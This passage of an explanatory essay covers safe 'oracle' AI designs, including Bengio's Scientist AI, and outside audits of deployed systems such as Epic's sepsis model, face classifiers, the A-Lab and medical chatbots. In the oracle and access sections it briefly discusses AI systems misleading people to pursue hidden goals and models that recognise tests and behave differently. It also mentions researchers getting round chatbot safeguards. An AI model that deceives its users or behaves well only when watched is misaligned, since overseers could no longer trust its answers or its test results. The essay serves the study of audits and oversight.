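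Unlike the counterfactual oracle, an oracle that chooses from a list can answer some questions that people can judge only after acting on the answer. A foundation could list 32 research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. It would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The foundation could use its own opinion of the two projects to make the comparison.

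However, this design works only if someone can list the possible answers in advance. The shopkeeper who needs to know about an export licence can do that easily. Nobody could have listed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof, so the design excludes the discoveries that make a very capable oracle attractive. Armstrong and O'Rourke also call an answer safe if it won't lead to the oracle's release. "No licence needed" meets that definition but could still be wrong and cost the shopkeeper £20,000.

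### Scientist AI

Both of these designs assume that the oracle wants the reward its developers have chosen. If training has given it some other goal, it may still have a reason to mislead people. The main current proposal is to build a predictor that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this predictor *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the project, is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks.

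The 2025 proposal has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Bengio and his co-authors want scientists to use the system for research, including research on building more capable AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

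Chatbots learn first by imitating text, so they may also pick up the motives of the people who wrote it. To avoid this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training its predictor, Scientist AI, to treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

Suppose a bank's director says that the bank is sound. The predictor starts with a 90% probability that it is. It estimates that a director would say so 95% of the time if the bank were sound and 80% of the time if it weren't. The new probability is

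(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.914

The statement raises the probability by just over one percentage point, because most directors of failing banks would say the same thing. The full system would aim to do this for everything in its data, starting from a broad range of theories and giving simpler ones more weight. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose hypotheses relevant to the answer, and the predictor would estimate the probability of each. People could read these hypotheses as an explanation.

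The main safeguard is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariance*. The developers train it on a fixed collection of data and can't choose between versions by seeing which one did better in use. If the predictor gave a bank a 99% chance of failing and that forecast caused the failure, it would therefore get no reward. The predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses between them using written rules that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig proposes his own rule for this choice.

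### How strong is the guarantee?

The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

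Those numbers are invented, and somebody would have to estimate them for an actual network. The proof is little more than a multiplication, so the guarantee depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. If a plan succeeded only when the guardrail missed 20 separate warnings, and each miss had an independent 10% chance, the chance of missing all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one fault could cause all 20 misses, much as two oracles can make the same mistake.

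They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They also reply that a hidden strategy would have to appear either in the Explainer's hypotheses or as a pattern of errors that training penalises, though they admit that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. This is a reasonable case for expecting less deliberate deception than from a system trained to please people, but it isn't yet evidence about a working machine.

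Scientist AI was still under development in late 2026. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for a method of separating claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished method. In July, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero (2026), announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. Canada and Germany awarded the organisation C$300 million in September, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. None of these announcements reports a test of a complete Scientist AI.

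### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if the predictor has no goals, people can easily use it to build a system that has them. Suppose a bank manager writes a short program that lists 50 things the bank could do the next day. Each day, the program asks the predictor how likely each option is to increase profits, carries out the most promising one, and includes the result in the next day's question. Together, the program and the unchanged predictor form an agent that pursues profit.

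Bengio and his co-authors themselves described this loop in 2025 as something a malicious user might build. They want technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it. They also explain why many people would want an agent. Companies compete for profit and countries for military advantage, and both kinds of competition favour systems that can act without waiting for a person. An employee who spends a minute approving each step of a 1,000-step job needs almost 17 hours. A company that stops asking for her approval finishes sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to stop too.

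If the guardrail automatically blocks another AI's action, no person decides whether to follow its answer. The guardrail then no longer meets the 2012 definition of an oracle, which required the system to affect the world only by answering questions.

Keeping the predictor separate still has an advantage, because an auditor could read in the manager's program that its goal was profit, whereas nobody can read a goal directly from a network's weights. But the 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor and leaves open whether an agent built around it would be safe.

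### Honest mistakes and broken promises

A predictor with no reason to mislead can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers depend on its data and starting assumptions, and not on what the answers would bring about. If a bank has hidden a fraud from everyone, an honest predictor may put the chance of a run on the bank at 10% when it is really 60%. The guardrail wouldn't help, because it relies on the same predictor and would rate publishing the forecast as safe. Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles could make the same mistake.

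Removing an oracle's motive to mislead makes its mistakes easier to find. A system that gains nothing by behaving well in tests has less reason to answer differently in use, so its test results are better evidence of how it will answer then.

Users would still need to know that the developers had followed the design. The short list of allowed answers is the easiest to confirm, because an engineer can read the few lines of code that reject any other answer. For a counterfactual oracle, she would have to inspect the random draw and all of the training. If the company also trained the oracle on customers' ratings, it would again have a reason to please them, even if every erasure worked.

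The safety of Scientist AI would be even harder to confirm, because it depends on how the developers prepared the data and chose between versions. If they trained five predictors and released the one that customers liked best in a trial, they would have broken the rule against selecting by consequences. A depositor who reads "10%" can't tell whether they did. To tell the depositor, someone would need the training records and the freedom to report what was in them.

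## What has outside scrutiny of deployed systems found?

Outside researchers have found serious faults in AI systems that hospitals, companies and the public were already using, and have sometimes confirmed a developer's claims. They rarely saw records of how a system was trained. Usually they compared its answers with a ground truth that the developer didn't control.

### A hospital alarm that missed most cases

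Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but doctors often can't be sure that sepsis has begun. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to a large share of US hospitals, released a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn them. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

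Epic claimed that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the X-ray network that looked for collapsed lungs scored 0.87. To calculate it, each patient with sepsis is paired with each patient without it, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 8 and 3, and three without it scored 5, 4 and 2, which makes six pairs. The 8 is higher than all three of the other group's scores and the 3 is higher than only the 2, so the patient with sepsis scored higher in four of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

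Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the claim at the University of Michigan's hospital. It was an Epic customer, so they could compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, the AUROC was only 0.63. They set the alert threshold at 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, and got these results:

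| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Patient had sepsis, but the model gave no alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Model gave an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Model gave an alert and the patient had sepsis | 843 (12% of alerts) |
| As above, and doctors had not given antibiotics promptly | 183 |

The last row matters most, because an alarm is of little use when doctors are already treating the patient. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find one with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

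In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would notice and when. It also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team ignored any score that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A nurse looking at an alert had no way of knowing about the different definitions.

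Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and had skipped the tuning that a hospital needs to do first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Nor would a higher threshold have changed the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks the patients.

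The sepsis model has also performed poorly at hospitals other than Michigan's. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results ranged from 0.54 at the worst hospital to 0.72 at the best, all below Epic's range.

### A second version, and a claim that held up

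Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a different kind of model, changed the methods that critics had questioned, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own patients' records. The audit may have prompted some of this, though Epic could have been planning a new version anyway. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new model. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

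Epic told researchers in a video meeting in February 2025 that the new version of its sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They measured AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, which they called consistent with Epic's figures. The new model also did better than the old one at all four sites. Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study that exposed the first version's flaws, so the confirmation comes partly from its earlier critics.

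The alarm is still far from reliable in use. With thresholds set to catch 60% of the cases the model could score, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model can't score a patient properly during the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before it could score them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm would have caught about 42 of every 100 patients there with sepsis (60% of the remaining 70).

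The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics for a suspected infection, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. This would be a mild version of the forecast that causes a bank run. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both models without anyone seeing the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them to care for patients.

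Three hospitals near Boston did run the new version silently in 2024. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used the hospitals' data to show how much the result depends on what researchers count. They first used only each patient's highest score, as most studies do. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. Then they checked hour by hour through each stay whether the latest scores correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

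The first method makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences, since she has to respond to each alert. But 0.62 may be too low for other hospitals, because these three had not adjusted the model to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions at sites that had adjusted the model, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over the next 12 hours.

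### Naming the companies

In 2017, face-analysis companies sold programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). None of the three companies had published accuracy figures on a standard test. Such figures might not have helped much, because 79.6% of the people in one standard photograph collection and 86.2% in another were lighter-skinned.

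The researchers needed only the access any customer had. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sent them to each program, and compared the replies with the right answers. No program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% could have reassured a customer who didn't check the rate for each group.

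Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether publishing the results had made a difference. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
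| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen sharply. Amazon and Kairos were about as inaccurate on these women as the named companies had been a year earlier. This suggests that companies fix faults that outsiders publicly criticise in their products, but are slower to look for faults that were criticised in a competitor's. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they might have been improving too. Amazon also complained that the researchers had not used its latest version.

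The second audit used the same photographs as the first. The named companies knew what kind of test they had failed, and could have improved their systems more on portraits of politicians than on faces in poor light. To rule this out, the auditors would have needed photographs the companies hadn't seen.

These error rates are now out of date. IBM said in 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis, and Microsoft began withdrawing its sex classifier in 2022. But researchers still use the method of reporting errors separately for each group. Wong, Currey and colleagues used it in their study of the new sepsis model, comparing groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group.

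### The 41 new materials

In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. It had aimed to make 58, all predicted by computer to be stable. AI software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products.

That last step is the hard one because different arrangements of atoms can produce similar X-ray patterns. The machine fires X-rays at the powder, and somebody has to judge which arrangement best fits the resulting pattern.

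Chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-analysed the X-ray data that the A-Lab team had published. In a January 2024 preprint, they reported "systematic errors all the way through", according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*. They concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials.

Many of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged differently from the predictions. Suppose the computer predicts a crystal in which two metals alternate like the squares of a chessboard. In the real powder, the same two metals may be scattered over those positions at random. If chemists have already made the random version, the robot has made a known material and mislabelled it as new. The predictions had left out this kind of disorder, and the software that analysed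 the X-ray patterns didn't reliably detect it.

Ceder replied that a person could have analysed the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did choose recipes and make powders without help, but not of the claim that the 41 materials were new, which depended on the analysis. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, says more cautiously that the A-Lab made dozens of compounds, "some of which may be new to science".

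Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, treat the episode as one of many. They blame hype for making researchers credulous. A scientist whose model does badly assumes she made a mistake and adjusts it, but if the model does surprisingly well, she may assume it has found something no human could. They have counted about 650 papers in 30 fields with an error called leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data, so a model can score well by remembering it. One group of papers claimed to predict the outbreak of civil wars with a score of well over 90%, which turned out to be the result of leakage.

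Peer review doesn't catch such errors reliably. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, points out that reviewers can't reproduce the AI models in the papers they read, so they have to trust the authors' description. The chemists could correct the A-Lab's claim within two months only because they had the X-ray data. Such access to data is less common than it should be. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not.

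They also cite evidence that criticism may have less effect in science than it had on the face-analysis companies. When a study fails to replicate, only 3% of the later papers that cite it also mention the failed replication. A failed replication doesn't always mean the original was wrong, but readers of the other 97% wouldn't know there was any doubt.

### Good models that didn't help

The sepsis model and the face classifiers gave wrong answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found, in a trial with 1,298 people in the UK, that a chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person who consults it.

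The case for using chatbots this way rested largely on exam results. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing tests, and health services have considered them as a "new front door" for patients. In a study of this use, three doctors wrote ten descriptions of people falling ill at home and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read one or two descriptions, then named the conditions they had considered and said what they would do. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

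| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when it read the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used chatbots. The chatbot users chose the right next step less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Even alone, the models averaged only 56.3% on that question.

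In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important. The participant supplied more details later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

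More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' answers. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots'. They often failed to pick out a right answer that was on the screen, whereas people in the puzzle experiments followed wrong advice too readily.

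Developers would not have found this fault with their usual tests. On some topics, a model scored over 80% on exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the answer right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

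Participants had only read about an illness, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully or might be too frightened to. All three models date from 2024, and their developers had released successors before the trial appeared in a journal. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care, and they want developers to test such systems with real users before release.

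### What the outsiders needed

| System | What outsiders used | Time from release or announcement to published test | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | The model's scores and patients' records | About 3 years | Staff of a hospital that used it |
| Microsoft's face classifier | The program's replies to photographs | About 3 years | Researchers at MIT and Microsoft |
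| A-Lab | Published X-ray data | About 2 months | University chemists |
| GPT-4o as a medical assistant | Conversations with 1,298 people | 21 months | Oxford researchers and partners |

Researchers found all of these faults without looking inside a model. Black-box access was enough to show that the sepsis alarm missed most cases and that face classifiers failed on darker-skinned women. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3, but the Oxford researchers learned more by watching people talk to it. But each study needed ground truth. The hospital had records of who developed sepsis, the face auditors had labelled photographs, and the trial had the judgment of seven doctors. Someone with black-box access to the sepsis model but no record of who developed sepsis could have watched the scores for years without learning how accurate they were.

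Black-box access was less useful for finding causes. Singh could explain the sepsis model's poor results because he knew how Epic had defined sepsis, which nobody could have worked out from the scores. Buolamwini and Gebru could show that the standard photograph collections contained few darker-skinned people, but the companies' training data might have been different. These faults also showed up often. A face classifier that failed on one woman in 10,000 would probably have passed, as would a model that had learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

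Universities and hospitals employed most of the testers, so they paid much of the cost. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions a partnership with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the companies she was auditing, which makes it harder to accuse her of bias against it.

A hospital that pays for the sepsis model also has to pay its own staff to find out whether it works. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to budget for this and to run a new model silently before anyone relies on it. A large teaching hospital can do so, but a small one may have no statisticians. It can't rely on the teaching hospital's results either, because the same model may do much better in one place than in another.

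### Do published audits exaggerate the problem?

Readers mostly hear about audits that found something wrong. Suppose researchers test 100 systems and 20 of them fail. If they publish all 20 failures but only 20 of the 80 passes, half of the published audits will describe a failure. A reader who took these audits as typical would put the failure rate at 50% instead of 20%.

Patel and colleagues offer a partial remedy, because they looked for every published test of one company's prediction tools instead of the famous ones. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For six of the tools, they could compare the outsiders' AUROC with Epic's own:

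| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outsiders' figure | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition will suddenly worsen | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death in the coming year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The first two rows come close to confirming Epic's figures. The result for suddenly worsening patients is the more convincing because it draws on seven studies and more than half a million patients, but it is an average of results that ranged from 0.63 in a small group of Covid patients to 0.85 at one hospital. All six figures were lower than Epic's, though some only slightly. This doesn't imply dishonesty, because Epic develops its models on data from a few hospitals, and a model usually works best on patients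 like those in its training data.

Patel and colleagues worry about a bias in the other direction. Researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make the tools look better than they are. A hospital that has spent a lot of money on an alarm also has little reason to announce that it doesn't work. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger, so the share of published audits with unfavourable results is a poor estimate of the share of deployed systems that are faulty.

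Auditors can reduce both biases by announcing a test before they know the result. The Oxford team registered its plan in advance, so other researchers could have noticed if the trial had gone well and the team had not published the results.

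## What access do academics need, and do current rules provide it?

Academics need permission to test systems already in use, records of real outcomes to check the systems' answers against, and freedom to publish the results. To explain a fault, they usually also need documents about how the company built the system. No current rule gives them all of this for AI in general. The Michigan researchers could test the sepsis alarm because their own hospital had bought it, and a university without a hospital could not have done the study.

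### Zittrain's remedies

Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of its intellectual debt, a public record of where people have used unexplained answers. He doesn't say what an entry would contain. For the water company that predicts burst pipes, a useful entry might give the number of homes that depend on the model, when someone last compared its predictions with dug-up pipes, and whether any staff could still choose pipes without it. Researchers could start with the entries where many people depend on answers that nobody has checked for years.

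US federal agencies publish an inventory of their own uses of AI, which had more than 1,700 entries in 2024. It is probably the closest existing thing to a register of AI systems that nobody can explain, but it leaves out private companies and mainly describes what each system is for, rather than whether anyone knows why it works.

A list would tell researchers where to look but wouldn't give them access, so Zittrain also suggests "academic mirroring and escrow" of hidden data sets and algorithms once they reach a certain level of public use. With mirroring, academics hold a working copy that they can study whenever they like, while with escrow, a trusted third party holds the copy and releases it on agreed terms. He compares the idea to patents, which inventors get in exchange for publishing their inventions, and to the plans people must file with a city before renovating a private building.

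Building plans are a better comparison than patents. An inventor who doesn't want to publish can do without a patent, but a homeowner has to file plans because a badly built wall can fall on other people.

### A triage program in escrow

Suppose 200 emergency departments use the same program to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency, and the law requires escrow for any program that helps decide the care of more than 100,000 people a year. Zittrain leaves the threshold and the terms open, so these details are only one way of doing it. The company would deposit the following with a public health-data centre:

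- every version of the trained model, with the dates when hospitals used it
- the code that prepares patients' records for the model, and each hospital's settings
- the training records, or secure access to them where privacy law forbids a copy
- documents that define what the model learned to predict
- the company's own test results, including the bad ones

A panel appointed by the health regulator would decide who may test the program. It would accept researchers who have no financial interest in the company or its rivals, are qualified to handle patient records, and have written down their question in advance. They would work on the centre's computers and take away only their results.

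The researchers begin with 500,000 visits from before the hospitals installed the program, so its advice can't have affected what happened. Of these patients, 2,000 died or needed intensive care within two days. The program would have put 90 of them (4.5%) in the two least urgent levels. Those 90 include 48 of the 400 patients over 80 (12%) and 42 of the other 1,600 (2.6%).

The documents reveal the cause of the gap, which nobody could have worked out from the ratings alone. The company trained the model to predict admission to intensive care. Hospitals often treat very frail patients elsewhere, so the model correctly learned that these patients seldom go to intensive care and rated them as less urgent.

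Next, the researchers run the same visits through the March and June versions of the program. The June version moves 3,000 patients down a level, nearly all of them with chest pain. The researchers can see this without knowing any patient's outcome. In the case of the imaginary discharge program, the same comparison would have revealed the change in an afternoon, though someone would still have had to show that the change made the program worse.

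The researchers could publish their method, the error rates for each age group and version, and the likely cause of any errors. They could not publish patients' records, the model itself, or a way for healthy people to jump the queue. The company would have 30 days to point out factual mistakes but could not block publication, and hospitals would hear about an urgent danger at once.

The copy held in escrow might not be the one in use. If a hospital runs the program on its own computers, staff can compare the two copies' digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. If the company runs the program remotely, staff would have to run the same test cases through both copies and compare the results. Escrow also wouldn't show how nurses respond to the program's advice, and it wouldn't fund research on the deposited copy.

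### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. They would let an auditor learn different things about the triage program:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The program's answers to her questions | How often it is wrong about patients whose outcomes she knows |
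| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | How close it came to a different answer |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain the model | Which small changes to a record would fool it, and what information it holds about a patient |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own tests | Why it makes certain mistakes, and whether the company knew |

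A black-box test can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but it can't prove that there are no others, however many questions the auditor asks. It also can't show which part of the system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. If it was the filter, the model might help anyone who later finds a way round it.

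White-box access makes it much quicker to find inputs that fool a system. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. To learn how to alter it, an auditor with black-box access could change each number slightly and query the system again, which takes 150,528 extra queries for a single round of changes. Other methods need fewer queries but give only estimates. An auditor with white-box access can get the exact answer with one calculation run backwards through the network.

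Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. To test whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics, for example, Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether its internal state reveals if a user has said she is conservative or liberal. If auditors find no trace of this information, the model is unlikely to be using it. The strength of this evidence depends on the auditors' tools, which may have missed a trace.

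*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any kind of model. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because some models can recognise a test and a company can change its system the day after the audit.

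For ordinary mistakes like the sepsis alarm's, documents and records of outcomes are probably more useful to academics than model weights. Deeper access matters more for rare or concealed faults, such as the hidden objective that only the teams with white-box access and training data found.

### Permission to test

Even black-box testing can lead a company to close a researcher's account or sue her. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research needed to find dangerous flaws, including attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The companies wanted to stop criminals, but the terms also covered researchers.

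Researchers have reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Researchers also risk being sued under two US laws, one against unauthorised access to a computer and the other against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted work.

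Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises:

- A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules about reporting flaws. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith.
- A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

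Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges, since only governments can offer that protection. The case for the promises rests partly on informal conversations among researchers who do this work, so nobody knows how many others the risk has discouraged. But the promises would do little harm to an honest company, since criminals could not claim the protection. OpenAI widened its own safe harbor to cover some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal.

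Other researchers asked the US government for an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the real obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms. If so, an exemption would have helped less than changes to the companies' terms of service.

### Auditing the largest developers

A safe harbor protects researchers who test a system from outside, but it doesn't let them see a company's records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors with secure access to confidential information regularly audit the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a public chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence about a riskier model that only employees use.

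They describe four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What auditors could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results chosen because they look good |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
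| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs |

Only the first level was in use when they wrote, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, among the first real examples. Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR checked the assessment using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees.

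The levels help a reader see what an audit could have missed. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so a clean report is no evidence that those statements are true. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them, but the companies couldn't credibly audit themselves.

These audits would not eliminate what Zittrain calls intellectual debt. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out the gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI for analysis, so a company could pass at the highest level even if its customers were forgetting how to do their jobs.

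### What the law provides

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives academics their strongest legal right of access. It lets them request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society such as the effect of recommendations on teenagers' mental health. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and make their results free to read. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then offer another way to provide suitable data.

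The full procedure has operated since 29 October 2025. The same article also covers researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

The procedure is close to what Zittrain wants, but it doesn't cover most of his examples. A hospital's triage program isn't an online platform, and a chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation.

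The EU's AI Act covers the models behind chatbots, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission can demand documents, ask for the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An academic may be one of those experts, but would then work on the Commission's questions under its confidentiality rules.

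A voluntary code of practice under the same Act is closer to the safe harbor proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The company still decides which applicants qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

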